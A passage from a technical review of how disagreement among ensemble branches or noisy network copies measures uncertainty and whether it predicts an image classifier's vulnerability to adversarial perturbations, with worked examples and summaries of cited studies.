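Many papers treat mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from not having seen enough data. Wimmer and colleagues doubt that it is a good one. They argue that if a very large number of branches spread their probabilities for "cat" evenly between 0 and 1, this represents complete ignorance and should get the highest possible score. But the mutual information in this case is only 0.193 nats, hardly more than for input A. If half the branches were certain of "cat" and half were certain of "dog", it would be 0.693 nats. This ordering is odd for a measure of ignorance but seems reasonable for a measure of how strongly the branches contradict each other.

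The same gap between two probabilities also gives a higher score when they are closer to 0 or 1. Two branches that give "cat" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have a mutual information of only 0.020 nats, although their labels differ. Two that give it 1.0 and 0.8 score 0.075 nats, although their labels agree. A score based on labels may be more useful to anyone who cares mainly about label changes.

Two papers give further reasons not to read the score as ignorance. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that mutual information requires the model's parameters to be random, as they are in Bayesian statistics. One can compute it for three fixed branches by imagining that one is picked at random, but the result then describes only those three branches, not every network that fits the data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that ensemble disagreement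 depends on how the networks were optimised. In one setting it analyses, every measure of spread shrinks to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. In another, where the networks fit the training data exactly, the variance comes from the random starting weights, and its size depends on a training setting. Low disagreement may therefore only mean that the training procedure made the branches alike.

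### Disagreement with one particular answer

Some systems do not answer with the average prediction. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) sorts scores by which model makes the prediction and what that prediction is compared with. The prediction can come from one fixed model, the average, or each model in turn, and it can be compared with a single reference model, the average, or all the models, which gives nine combinations. Mutual information compares each model in turn with the average. Comparing each model with all the models gives the average pairwise KL divergence, which is 0.41 nats for input A if each branch's zero divergence from itself is included. This score has no upper limit, and it becomes infinite if one branch gives a class zero probability and another does not.

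In tests on data like the training data, Schweighofer and colleagues found that a measure works best when it matches the model that makes the prediction. BORT, for example, answers with a single branch, so spread around an average that it never uses is not obviously the right thing to measure. *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) covers the case where one selected model, q, makes the predictions and the others serve only to measure uncertainty. The score then splits into two parts:

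(1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ‖q) = mutual information + KL(p̄‖q)

For input A, this gives 0.19 + 0.15 = 0.34 if the answer comes from branch 1 and 0.19 + 0.34 = 0.53 if it comes from branch 3. The score is higher when the answer comes from the dissenting branch.

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, use a similar idea inside a single network. They attached six classifiers at points between 15% and 90% of the way through the network's computation, and measured how far the final prediction lay from each of the earlier ones:

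confusion = Σᵢ ‖p_final − pᵢ‖₁

The ℓ1 distance, written ‖·‖₁, adds up the absolute differences across the classes. It lies between 0 and 2, so six classifiers give a total between 0 and 12. If branch 3 gave the final answer for input A, the total would be 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4. Kaya and colleagues then subtracted the average for the training images and divided by the standard deviation, which removes the fixed range but leaves the ranking unchanged. The metric includes disagreement among the earlier classifiers only where it shows up as distance from the final one.

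They tested the metric on a VGG-16 network that classifies Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The average confusion score was −0.29 when the final prediction was right and 0.71 when it was wrong, a gap of one standard deviation of the training scores. This is partly because, for 16% of all test images, at least one earlier classifier was right and the final one was wrong, so they had to disagree.

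Kaya and colleagues also compared confusion with the network's ordinary confidence. Of the misclassified images, 5.5% had a lower confusion score than the average correct prediction, whereas 24% had higher confidence than that average. This favours confusion, but the two averages, used as cut-offs, may flag different shares of the correctly classified images, so the comparison does not show which score is better at the same false-alarm rate. The test also used unaltered images and looked for ordinary mistakes, so it does not show that confusion predicts whether an attack would succeed, or that it detects one.

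The next table gives the range of each score and its value for input A. All of them are 0 for input B.

| Score | Range | Input A | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise disagreement | 0 to 1 | 0.67 | How confident the branches are |
| Variation ratio | 0 to at most 1 − 1/K | 0.33 | Confidence, and how the minority votes split |
| Label change rate, branch 1 as reference | 0 to 1 | 0.50 | Confidence, and whether the other branches agree with each other |
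| Variance, summed over classes | 0 to (K − 1)/K | 0.16 | Relative differences between small probabilities |
| Mutual information (Jensen–Shannon divergence) | 0 to at most ln K or ln M | 0.19 | Doubt that all branches share |
| Average pairwise KL divergence | 0 to infinity | 0.41 | Doubt that all branches share |
| Confusion before rescaling, branch 3 as final answer | 0 to 2 per earlier classifier | 2.4 | Shared doubt, and most disagreement among the earlier classifiers |

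### Scores for one input and for a whole dataset

All these scores apply to a single input. Other measures use the same quantities to describe how much two networks differ over a whole dataset, so they cannot flag an individual image. Klabunde and Lemmerich, for example, trained 50 networks on each of several datasets and averaged the pairwise label disagreement over all test cases. The networks' accuracy limits this average. Two networks that are each 95% accurate can disagree on 0% to 10% of cases, and they reach 10% only if they never make a mistake on the same case.

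An average can also hide where networks disagree. Klabunde and Lemmerich studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. In one set of networks with an accuracy of 90.8%, two networks disagreed on 3.3% of nodes on average. The rate was 1.6% for nodes that one of the two classified correctly and 20% for nodes it got wrong.

The kappa statistic is another measure for whole datasets. It corrects the rate of agreement for the agreement that one would expect by chance:

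κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the product of the shares of images that the two networks assign to a class, summed over all classes. If two networks agree on 90% of images and each labels half the images "cat" and half "dog", chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.8. If each instead labels 90% of them "cat" and the rest "dog", chance agreement is 82% and κ is only 0.44. For a single image, κ is useless because it is 0 if the labels differ and undefined (0 divided by 0) if they agree.

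Wei and Liu (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception*, use both kinds of measure. Before deployment, they compute kappa for every possible team from a pool of networks and keep the most varied teams, which have low values. A pool of ten networks gives 1,013 teams of two or more. At run time, they compare the predictions for each input using ℓ1 distances and raise an alert if the disagreement is too large. A low kappa shows that a team often disagrees, but not that it disagrees on adversarial images.

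### The number of branches

Scores based on labels are coarse when there are few branches. Three branches can all agree, split two to one, or all differ, so the variation ratio has three possible values and many images tie. Scores based on probabilities vary continuously, but they are still rough estimates when there are few branches. Wimmer and colleagues note that ensembles usually have only five to ten members because each takes so long to train, and that this small number particularly affects the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

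Small ensembles also give systematically lower scores. If M branches are drawn at random from a larger population, their expected variance score is (M − 1)/M of the population's value. This factor is 0.67 for three branches, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. About the same factor applies to mutual information, which is roughly a weighted variance. A threshold chosen with three branches would therefore flag too many images if used with ten.

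Altered copies of a network need no training, so one can use many more of them. If the true label change rate for an image is 5%, the standard error of the estimate is about 7 percentage points with 10 copies and about 1 point with 500. To avoid running hundreds of copies on every image, Wang and colleagues use a sequential test. They run one copy at a time, update the odds that the image's label change rate is below the threshold, and stop when the odds reach about 19 to 1 either way.

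For one of their CIFAR-10 settings, the threshold was a label-change rate of about 6%. Each copy that changes the label multiplies the odds by 0.82, and each copy that keeps it multiplies them by 1.013. Fifteen changes in a row are enough to raise an alarm, but clearing an image whose label never changes takes about 230 copies. Clearing an image whose label changes occasionally takes longer, because each change needs about 16 more copies that keep the label to offset it. The test is slowest on images whose rate is close to the threshold.

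### Overconfident branches

Scores based on probabilities rely on the branches' confidences being on the same scale. A well-calibrated network is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, but many networks are overconfident. If the branches in the example had logits twice as large, their probabilities for "cat" on input A would become 0.988, 0.988 and 0.155. No label would change, but the mutual information would rise from 0.19 to 0.41 nats.

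Differences in calibration can also produce disagreement where there was none. If only one branch had doubled its logits on input B, the probabilities would be 0.7, 0.7 and 0.845, and the mutual information would be 0.013 instead of 0. That is small, but the average score on clean images in the satellite experiments by Anumasa and colleagues was only 0.023.

The usual remedy is to calibrate the branches on held-out data, for example by dividing each branch's logits by a constant. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) calibrates each of five networks separately before computing the mutual information between them. Calibrating only the averaged prediction could leave the branches on different scales. Calibration on clean images also does not guarantee calibrated probabilities on attacked ones.

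### Setting a threshold

Turning a score into an alarm requires a threshold. The standard approach is to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, score clean images not used in training, and set the threshold so that only that share of them exceeds it. With 1,000 clean images and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 50th highest score. A new clean image from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it, though the rate for any particular threshold will vary by chance, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 images and 2.2 for 100.

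Training images are unsuitable for setting the threshold, because the branches have learned their labels and agree more on these images than on new ones. The threshold would be too low, and the false-alarm rate higher than intended. Any change in the images has a similar effect. Blurring raised the average mutual information in the satellite experiments more than tenfold, so a threshold set on sharp images would probably flag many harmless blurred ones. Coarse scores also limit the choice of false-alarm rates. If three branches disagree about 8% of clean images and all pick different classes for 0.3%, the variation ratio allows a false-alarm rate of 8% or 0.3%, but not 5%.

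Wang and colleagues instead set their threshold by taking the upper end of the 99% confidence interval for the average label change rate on clean images and multiplying it by a constant between 1 and 3. This does not fix the false-alarm rate in advance, because an average does not determine how many images lie above it. With a constant of 1, their four ways of altering the network gave false-alarm rates of 5% to 10% on MNIST and 15% to 26% on CIFAR-10.

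What counts as a false alarm also depends on whether disagreement is used to detect attacks or to predict vulnerability. Measuring the false-alarm rate for attack detection requires only clean images, but for vulnerability prediction one must also attack those images to find out which resist. Suppose 500 of 1,000 clean images are attackable, and a threshold flags 50 images, 45 of them attackable. As an attack detector, it has a false-alarm rate of 5%, because all 50 flagged images are clean. As a predictor of vulnerability, it has a false-alarm rate of 1%, because it flags 5 of the 500 resistant images, but it finds only 9% of the attackable ones.

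## Why disagreement and ease of attack are linked, and where the link breaks

A disagreement score measures how much the branches' predictions differ on an unmodified input. Whether an attacker can flip the combined prediction also depends on how quickly the predictions change as the input changes. The score can therefore predict vulnerability only if it contains information about d(x), the smallest perturbation that flips the combined prediction. A first-order approximation, which treats the network as linear near the input, shows when this is likely.

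### The margin divided by its gradient

The input gradient of the margin, written ∇m(x), lists how fast the margin changes with each input value, and its norm measures how steeply the network responds. A perturbation of a given ℓ2 length lowers the margin most if it points directly against the gradient. The drop is then its length times the gradient's norm. The margin reaches zero when the drop equals m(x), which gives the rule

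d(x) ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖₂

For example, suppose a CIFAR-10 image has a margin of 0.8 and a gradient with 3,072 entries of size 0.01. The gradient's ℓ2 norm is 0.55, so the estimated ℓ2 distance is 1.44. For an ℓ∞ budget, one divides instead by the sum of the entries' absolute values, 30.7. This gives an estimated distance of 0.026, or 6.6/255, so the image is attackable at 8/255. With more than two classes, one has to repeat the calculation for each rival class and take the smallest result, because the runner-up is not always the easiest class to reach.

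Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved the same relation for the loss. To first order, an attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the norm of the loss's input gradient. In their experiments, average gradient norms and vulnerability rose and fell together. They also found that training a network past its minimum loss could improve accuracy, but made the gradients much steeper and the network easier to attack. More accurate branches usually disagree less, so longer training could lower disagreement while raising vulnerability.

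The rule also applies to inputs other than images. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) applies a version of it to financial text classifiers, where the attacker paraphrases a sentence and a second model measures how much its meaning has changed. The paper divides the margin by how far the classifier's internal representation can move towards the boundary per unit of change in meaning. If the result is below the budget, the rule predicts a flip.

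The rule is exact only if the boundary is flat and the gradient constant. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in 2016 that boundaries curve little near the data, a result cited in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026). But some networks have a very small gradient at the input and a large one a short distance away. For these networks, the rule greatly overestimates the distance. Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that attackers can get round defences that hide gradients in this way.

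### How disagreement can track the distance

Disagreement can reflect either part of the rule, the margin or the gradient. As an idealised example, suppose the branches have the same steepness g and flat, parallel boundaries whose positions differ slightly, with a standard deviation of s. The combined boundary lies at their average position. A branch's margin is positive if the branch favours the combined prediction and negative if it favours the rival class. For an input at distance D from the combined boundary, the branches' margins have a mean of gD and a standard deviation of gs.

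If the input's average distance D from the branches' boundaries is small compared with the standard deviation s of the boundary positions, the boundaries fall on different sides of the input and the branches give different labels. Their positive and negative margins then partly cancel, so a split vote tends to go with a small average margin. With normally distributed positions and s = 0.1, about 31% of branches give the minority label at D = 0.05, 2.3% at 0.2 and 0.003% at 0.4. Label disagreement therefore ranks inputs by ease of attack only near the boundary. Five branches will almost always give the same label at distances of both 0.4 and 0.8, although an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 could change the label of either input.

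Steepness has a separate effect. Because the margins have a standard deviation of gs, steep branches differ more than shallow ones even if their boundaries are no further apart. A large spread can therefore be a sign of a steep response. But the average margin also grows with steepness, so the spread means little until one compares it with the margin. Dividing one by the other removes g:

D = s × (average margin) / (spread of the margins)

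Doubling every logit doubles both the margin and the spread and leaves D unchanged. It doesn't move any branch's boundary, but it can still raise the mutual information, as in the earlier example of overconfident branches.

Under this formula, disagreement ranks inputs correctly only if s is about the same for all of them. Suppose one image has a margin of twice the spread and s = 0.1, so its distance is 0.2. Another has a margin equal to the spread and s = 0.4, so its distance is 0.4. The branches disagree more about the second image relative to its margin, yet it is twice as hard to attack.

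### Two branches at right angles

Real branches' boundaries are not parallel, and the angle between their gradients matters as much as their margins. The following example uses two linear branches with gradients of norm 1 and averages their margins to get the combined prediction.

| Branch gradients | Branch margins | Average margin | Norm of average gradient | Distance to combined boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
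| At right angles | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| At right angles | 3 and −1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Identical | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Identical | 3 and −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Disagreement alone does not determine an input's distance from the decision boundary. Branches with margins of 1 and 1 agree completely, while branches with margins of 3 and −1 give different labels and have a mutual information of 0.28 nats. If the gradients are the same in both cases, so is the distance. An input with margins of 3 and −1 and gradients at right angles is harder to attack than one with margins of 1 and 1 and identical gradients, even though only the first shows disagreement. Averaging the branches' probabilities instead of their margins would not change this, because with two branches and two classes the average probability is one half exactly when the margins sum to zero.

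Gradients at right angles help because no single direction is best for attacking both branches. The same calculation works for M branches whose gradients have a norm of 1 and the same cosine c between every pair:

norm of average gradient = √((1 + (M − 1)c) / M)

With c = 0, four branches give twice the distance of one branch with the same margin. With c = 0.5, two branches increase it by 15% and ten by 35%, and no number of branches can increase it by more than 41%. Some training methods are designed to lower c directly.

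Disagreement can have opposite meanings depending on whether we compare inputs or networks. Among the inputs to one network, those with more disagreement may lie closer to the decision boundary and so be easier to attack. Among different networks, those whose branches have very different gradients may disagree more on average but be harder to attack. A finding that varied ensembles resist attacks better therefore does not show whether the inputs they disagree on are the vulnerable ones or the safe ones.

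### Noisy copies of one network

For slightly altered copies of a single network, one can calculate how the spread of the margins relates to the gradient. As an illustration, suppose the first layer is dense, meaning that every unit receives every input value, so it computes z = Wx from the image x. Each copy adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight in W. The noise in each first-layer output then has a standard deviation of σ‖x‖, because the output is a sum of noisy weights multiplied by the input values. To first order, the effect on the margin is

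spread of the margin across copies = σ‖x‖ · ‖∇_z m‖

where ∇_z m is the gradient of the margin with respect to z. An attacker can change z only by changing x, and the gradient with respect to x is Wᵀ∇_z m. Its norm is at most ‖W‖ · ‖∇_z m‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Combining the two gives

‖∇ₓm‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / (σ‖x‖)) × (spread of the margin across copies)

By the margin rule, d(x) is then at least about (σ‖x‖/‖W‖) × (margin/spread). This has the same form as the formula for parallel boundaries, with σ‖x‖/‖W‖ in place of the unknown s.

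Suppose σ = 0.01, ‖x‖ = 25 and ‖W‖ = 4, so that σ‖x‖/‖W‖ is 0.0625. An image with a margin of 4 and a spread of 0.5 has an estimated distance of at least 0.5. With a margin of 1 and the same spread, the estimate is at least 0.125. If the noise is normally distributed, about 2.3% of copies change the second image's label and practically none change the first's. The label change rate that Wang and colleagues use would separate these two images, but it would not separate the first from an image with a margin of 8, because it would be zero for both. The spread of the margins loses less information, and 20 copies are enough to estimate it to within about 16%.

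The bound works in only one direction. A small spread together with a large margin suggests that the boundary is far away, but a large spread does not prove that it is close, because the margin may depend on combinations of first-layer outputs that no change to the image can produce. Noise in later layers increases the spread and loosens the bound. Convolutional layers need a different formula because they reuse each weight at many positions, which correlates the noise in their outputs. All of this relies on the first-order approximation, so a network that is flat at x and steep nearby would still look safe.

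This derivation does not apply to branches trained independently from different random weights. It assumes that the copies differ by noise of a known size with no preferred direction, and that the differences are small enough for the margin to respond linearly. Even if two such branches computed the same function, their hidden units could be in a different order, so their weights could differ greatly while the spread of their margins was zero. How much the branches disagree depends on what they learned from the data, and no fixed factor converts that disagreement into a gradient. For instance, if two branches compute the same margin of 1, each with a gradient norm of 5, the distance is 0.2 but the spread is zero.

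### Branches that share a weakness

The most serious problem for vulnerability prediction is when the branches agree but are easily fooled, because the disagreement score is low despite the vulnerability. This is also fairly likely to happen. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that networks rely partly on patterns that predict the label in the data but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. *D4* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2022) cites this work for the point that ensemble members tend to learn the same fragile patterns, so one perturbation can fool them all.

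Demontis and colleagues described this transfer of attacks in 2019 in terms of gradient alignment. If an attacker moves an input against one branch's gradient, a second branch's margin falls by the length of the perturbation times the second branch's gradient norm times the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If the branches have equal gradient norms and margins, flipping the second takes a perturbation twice as long as flipping the first when the cosine is 0.5, and the same length when it is 1. The branches' margins on the clean input do not determine the cosine.

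Stevinson and colleagues offer an explanation of why separately trained networks end up with aligned gradients. A network often represents more features than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so activating one changes the network's reading of others. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart. Activating the first at strength 1 then lowers the network's reading of each of the other two by 0.5. In ordinary images, few features are active at once and this interference stays small, but an attacker can change many inputs slightly so that their interference adds up in favour of the wrong class.

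They tested the idea on small synthetic networks, where each input value was evidence for one class and the correct label was the class with the most evidence, so they could check that an attack had not changed the correct label. The networks had to represent the classes in a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The perturbations that PGD found pointed in almost exactly the direction the theory predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attack attempts succeeded.

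To study whether attacks on one network also fool another, networks were trained from different random seeds on data with varying correlations. With uncorrelated inputs, each network arranged its features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred.

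They also prove that two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation or reflection have identical best attack directions. Comparing the internal features of two branches can therefore make the branches seem more diverse than they are. Training that only pushes internal features apart could produce rotated versions of the same solution, and one perturbation would fool them just as easily.

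It is less clear how much of this applies to ordinary networks. In vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, the pattern of interference between the ten CIFAR-10 classes was similar across random seeds, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. This makes shared weaknesses plausible, but the transfer rates come from the synthetic networks. The interference pattern also predicted the structure of attacks better when the last layer was narrower. The correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions for the ten classes, 0.81 with three, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten. Strong weight decay, which penalises large weights, raised it to 0.79 in networks without a deliberately narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make networks vulnerable, not that it is necessary.

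### Confident branches that contradict each other

Branches can also disagree strongly on an input that is hard to attack. Suppose two branches have gradients at right angles with a norm of 1, and margins of 9 and −5. The average margin is 2, and the distance to the decision boundary is 2.83. The mutual information is 0.67 nats, close to its maximum of 0.69 for two branches. Another input with the same gradients but margins of 0.5 and 0.5 has no disagreement and a distance of only 0.71. Ranking by disagreement would rate the first input as more vulnerable, although the second is easier to attack.

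Confidence is no better here if the system averages probabilities. The branches give the winning class probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.0067, which average to 0.503, so the combined prediction looks like a near tie. The distance to the boundary is still 2.83, because both branches are so confident that small changes hardly affect their probabilities. Even the margin rule gives a distance of only 0.99 when applied to the averaged probabilities, because it extrapolates linearly and their gradient shrinks as the attacker approaches the boundary.

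Equally accurate branches trained on the same data probably do not often contradict each other this strongly on ordinary images. Such strong disagreement is more likely between specialised branches, such as the city and highway experts that Pavlitska and colleagues combined.

### Random changes and chosen changes

Several of the methods for getting parallel predictions rely on random variation, whether in the image, the weights or the active units. An input can be stable under random variation and still be easy to attack. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, study this for random changes to the image. They consider an input at distance ε from a flat boundary and a random perturbation from a ball of radius δ around it, with δ at least ε. In n dimensions, the probability that the perturbation changes the label is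 at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

This is because a random direction in many dimensions is almost at right angles to any given direction. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, typically only about 1/55 of a random perturbation's length lies along the gradient. Even if the random perturbations are ten times as long as the smallest adversarial one, the bound is about 1 in 10 million.

To test this on real data, Sutton and colleagues split three image datasets into two-class tasks and trained a network for each task. They attacked each image with a gradient-based method. Where the attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to two, five or ten times the size of the adversarial perturbation. They also tested two existing ImageNet classifiers. The table gives results on test images. For the first three datasets, these are medians over the two-class tasks.

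| Dataset | Images the attack flipped | Of these, flipped by any of 2,000 random perturbations: 2× size | 5× size | 10× size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53% | 0.1% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 77% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97% | – | – | 1.4% |

Random perturbations are a poor way to find vulnerable images, but they work better than the theorem suggests. With a flat boundary, 2,000 perturbations of ten times the adversarial size should flip at most about 0.02% of CIFAR-10 images, but they flipped 41%. The boundaries may curve at that distance, or the attack may not have found the smallest adversarial perturbation. If the true distance were half the measured one, the bound on the chance that each random perturbation flips an image would rise from 1 in 10 million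 to about 1 in 100.

Sutton and colleagues also describe a case where random perturbations do reveal vulnerability. If there is no gap between the data and the boundary, the probability that a random perturbation flips the label stays above a fixed value however many dimensions there are. Even a small gap makes that probability shrink towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. Random variation can therefore pick out inputs that lie almost on the boundary, but miss those slightly further away that are still well within the attacker's budget.

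This result applies to label changes, and a score that records the margin can do better. If the response is linear, a random perturbation as long as the distance to the boundary changes a CIFAR-10 image's margin by about 1/55 of its value. That is too small to change the label, but the spread of these changes across perturbations is proportional to the gradient's norm, so in principle a few dozen random perturbations are enough to estimate the distance. The derivation for noisy weights works for the same reason. In practice, the estimate reflects only the gradient near the input, and an attack that takes many steps can exploit steeper regions further away.

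### Branches that use different parts of the input

If shared patterns make branches fail together, giving each branch different information should help. Hooda and colleagues did this in D4, a system that detects AI-generated images. D4 converts each image into frequencies, from broad gradations to fine detail, and divides them among four networks so that no two use the same frequency. Changing a frequency then affects only one network, so the networks' input gradients are always exactly at right angles.

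Hooda and colleagues use this to limit how many directions an attacker can choose from. For a single network, let g be the gradient of the loss, γ the increase in loss that causes a mistake, and ε the ℓ2 budget. The question is how many perturbations can all succeed while being at right angles to one another. Such perturbations have to share the gradient between them, and earlier work by Tramèr and colleagues showed that their number is at most

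k = ε²‖g‖² / γ²

Since γ/‖g‖ is the first-order distance to the boundary, k is the square of the ratio of the budget to that distance. A budget four times the distance allows 16 such directions.

If an attacker has to fool n similar networks with disjoint inputs at once, the limit falls by a factor of n, so four networks reduce a limit of 16 directions to 4. This matches the example of branches at right angles, where four branches doubled the distance. For ℓ∞ budgets the factor is n², but that result holds only on average over a random construction of the perturbations. The full reduction also requires that an image count as fake if any one network flags it. With a majority vote, the attacker has to fool only two of the four networks, and the ℓ2 factor falls to about 2.

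The bound compares the ensemble with one of its own members, which uses only a quarter of the frequencies, rather than with a single network that uses all of them. Whether splitting the input helps overall therefore has to be tested. Hooda and colleagues tested six black-box attacks on generated pictures of bedrooms. The most effective attack succeeded on 93% of images against a single network that used all the frequencies and on 28% against the four-network ensemble. Average precision on unattacked images, a measure of detection quality, fell from 98% to 93%. They did not test white-box attacks on the image detector.

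Splitting the frequencies helped much less on CIFAR-10, where Hooda and colleagues did use a white-box attack. At an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, the four networks kept 60% accuracy and a single network kept 2%. The four networks' accuracy fell to 1% at 4/255 and to 0% at 8/255. Gradients at right angles force the attacker to use a larger perturbation but do not prevent the attack, because the attacker can add together one perturbation for each network. Hooda and colleagues say they know of no way to represent CIFAR-10 images with the redundancy that makes the method work on generated images.

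The bound does not involve disagreement on the clean image. Four networks can give an image identical probabilities, and therefore a disagreement score of zero, whether they are disjoint with gradients at right angles or share a weakness.

### Subtracting or gating instead of averaging

Separating the branches' gradients protects a system only if the system averages its branches or takes a vote. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) analyses a design that subtracts one branch from another. Attention in a transformer sets how much weight each part of the input gets. Differential attention computes two sets of weights, A₁ and A₂, and uses A₁ − λA₂, where λ typically starts at 0.8, so that distractions common to both cancel out. These internal branches do not make predictions, so they have no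 disagreement score in the usual sense, but their gradients combine by the same mathematics.

The subtraction reverses the effect of the angle. The table gives the norm of the combined gradient for two branches whose gradients each have a norm of 1.

| Angle between the gradients | Averaged | Subtracted, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (same direction) | 1 | 0.2 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| 180° (opposed) | 0 | 1.8 |

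Takahashi and colleagues argue that training a network with differential attention encourages opposed gradients, because subtracting one branch from the other sharpens the network's focus only if the two respond differently to the same regions. They found that opposed gradients were common in trained networks, and that single-layer transformers with differential attention were easier to attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than those with ordinary attention.

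The gradient formula does not explain all their results. It predicts that when the gradients are opposed, sensitivity keeps growing with λ. But on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1/255, the attack success rate rose from 41% with a starting λ of 0.5 to 85% at 0.8, then fell to 42% at 0.95. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that too much subtraction cancels the effect. At the same budget, networks with more layers of differential attention were harder to attack, and with enough layers they were harder to attack than ordinary transformers. Takahashi and colleagues attribute this to repeated cancellation of noise. The advantage disappeared at 4/255. The formula falls short partly because it describes the attention weights and not the margin, and a steeper network is easier to attack only if its margin does not also grow.

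A gated mixture of experts offers a more direct link between disagreement and vulnerability, because the attacker can change the gate as well as the experts. Suppose the gate gives weight w to an expert with margin m₁ and weight 1 − w to an expert with margin m₂. The gradient of the combined margin is then

w∇m₁ + (1 − w)∇m₂ + (m₁ − m₂)∇w

The last term is the gradient of the gate multiplied by the difference between the experts' margins. If the experts have equal margins, shifting weight from one to the other does not change the combined margin. If their margins are 3 and −1 and the gate's gradient has a norm of 0.5, the term has a norm of 2. An attacker may then be able to flip the combined prediction by moving weight to the dissenting expert, without changing either expert's answer.

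## Whether disagreement on a clean input predicts that an attack can flip it

In theory, the disagreement score can rise, fall or stay the same as inputs get easier to attack, so the relationship has to be measured in trained networks. One can compute the score on each clean input, attack the combined prediction on the same input, and check whether the inputs whose predictions flipped had higher scores than the rest. The hard parts are deciding which inputs count as attackable and making sure the score adds information beyond the margin.

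### Deciding which inputs are attackable

Attacks give only an upper bound on d(x). A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the prediction. Some certificates use a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input. As Ngnawé and colleagues note, the margin is then at most L times the distance to the boundary, which gives

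d(x) ≥ m(x) / L

For an image with a margin of 0.8 and L = 20, the distance is at least 0.04. If an attack flips the image with a change of 0.07, the true distance is between 0.04 and 0.07. The image is then attackable at a budget of 0.08 and resistant at 0.03, but at 0.05 it could be either.

Suppose an attack flips 450 of 1,000 images and a certificate covers another 350. Computing the AUROC twice, with the remaining 200 images counted first as attackable and then as resistant, shows how much the result depends on them. But a certificate that uses a single Lipschitz constant L for the whole network would favor the margin over other scores. It covers exactly the images whose margin exceeds a fixed value, so the margin would predict perfectly which images are covered.

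Most tests use attacks alone, so the attacks need to be strong. Whether a weak attack fails can depend on the disagreement itself. In the earlier example of two confident branches with margins of 9 and −5, the gradient of the averaged probability comes almost entirely from the less confident branch. An attack that follows this gradient may miss the smallest change that flips the prediction, and fail. The test would then count a high-disagreement image as resistant although it is attackable, which makes disagreement look like a worse predictor than it is. Attacking the average of the branches' logits usually avoids this problem.

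Ordinary mistakes can distort the result in the other direction. Robustness evaluations often count an image that the network already misclassifies as a successful attack. If the network gets 15% of images wrong and an attack flips another 35%, then 30% of the counted successes are ordinary mistakes. Disagreement often detects mistakes fairly well, as Kaya and colleagues found for their confusion score, so including them would overstate how well it predicts flips. The definition of d(x) avoids this because its only criterion is whether the prediction changes.

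The choice of network matters too, because undefended networks have hardly any resistant images at the usual budgets. One can either use adversarially trained networks or rank the images by their estimated d(x) and check whether the disagreement score ranks them in the opposite order. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, measures how well two rankings match. It is the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For example, four images might have distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 and disagreement scores of 0.30, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.02. In five of the six pairs, the image with the smaller distance has the higher score, so τ is 1/6 − 5/6 = −0.67.

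Ngnawé and colleagues used this measure to compare the margin with the distance to the boundary in adversarially trained networks. The correlation reached 0.86, so the margin put about 93% of pairs in the right order. They also proved that the margin can perfectly separate attackable from resistant inputs at every budget if and only if it ranks all inputs by distance.

Suppose image A is closer to the decision boundary than image B but has a lower disagreement score. At any attack budget between their two distances, an attack can flip A but not B, yet any score threshold that flags A also flags B. A good result at 8/255 therefore does not guarantee a good result at 4/255, so a test should report either results at several budgets or a rank correlation.

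### Comparing the score with the margin

Computing the margin takes only one forward pass, and a system that already runs several branches can compute the margin of their combined prediction without another pass. A disagreement score is therefore useful for predicting vulnerability only if it adds information that the margin lacks. It could add little for most of the adversarially trained networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, because the margin alone predicted vulnerability with an AUROC of at least 0.93.

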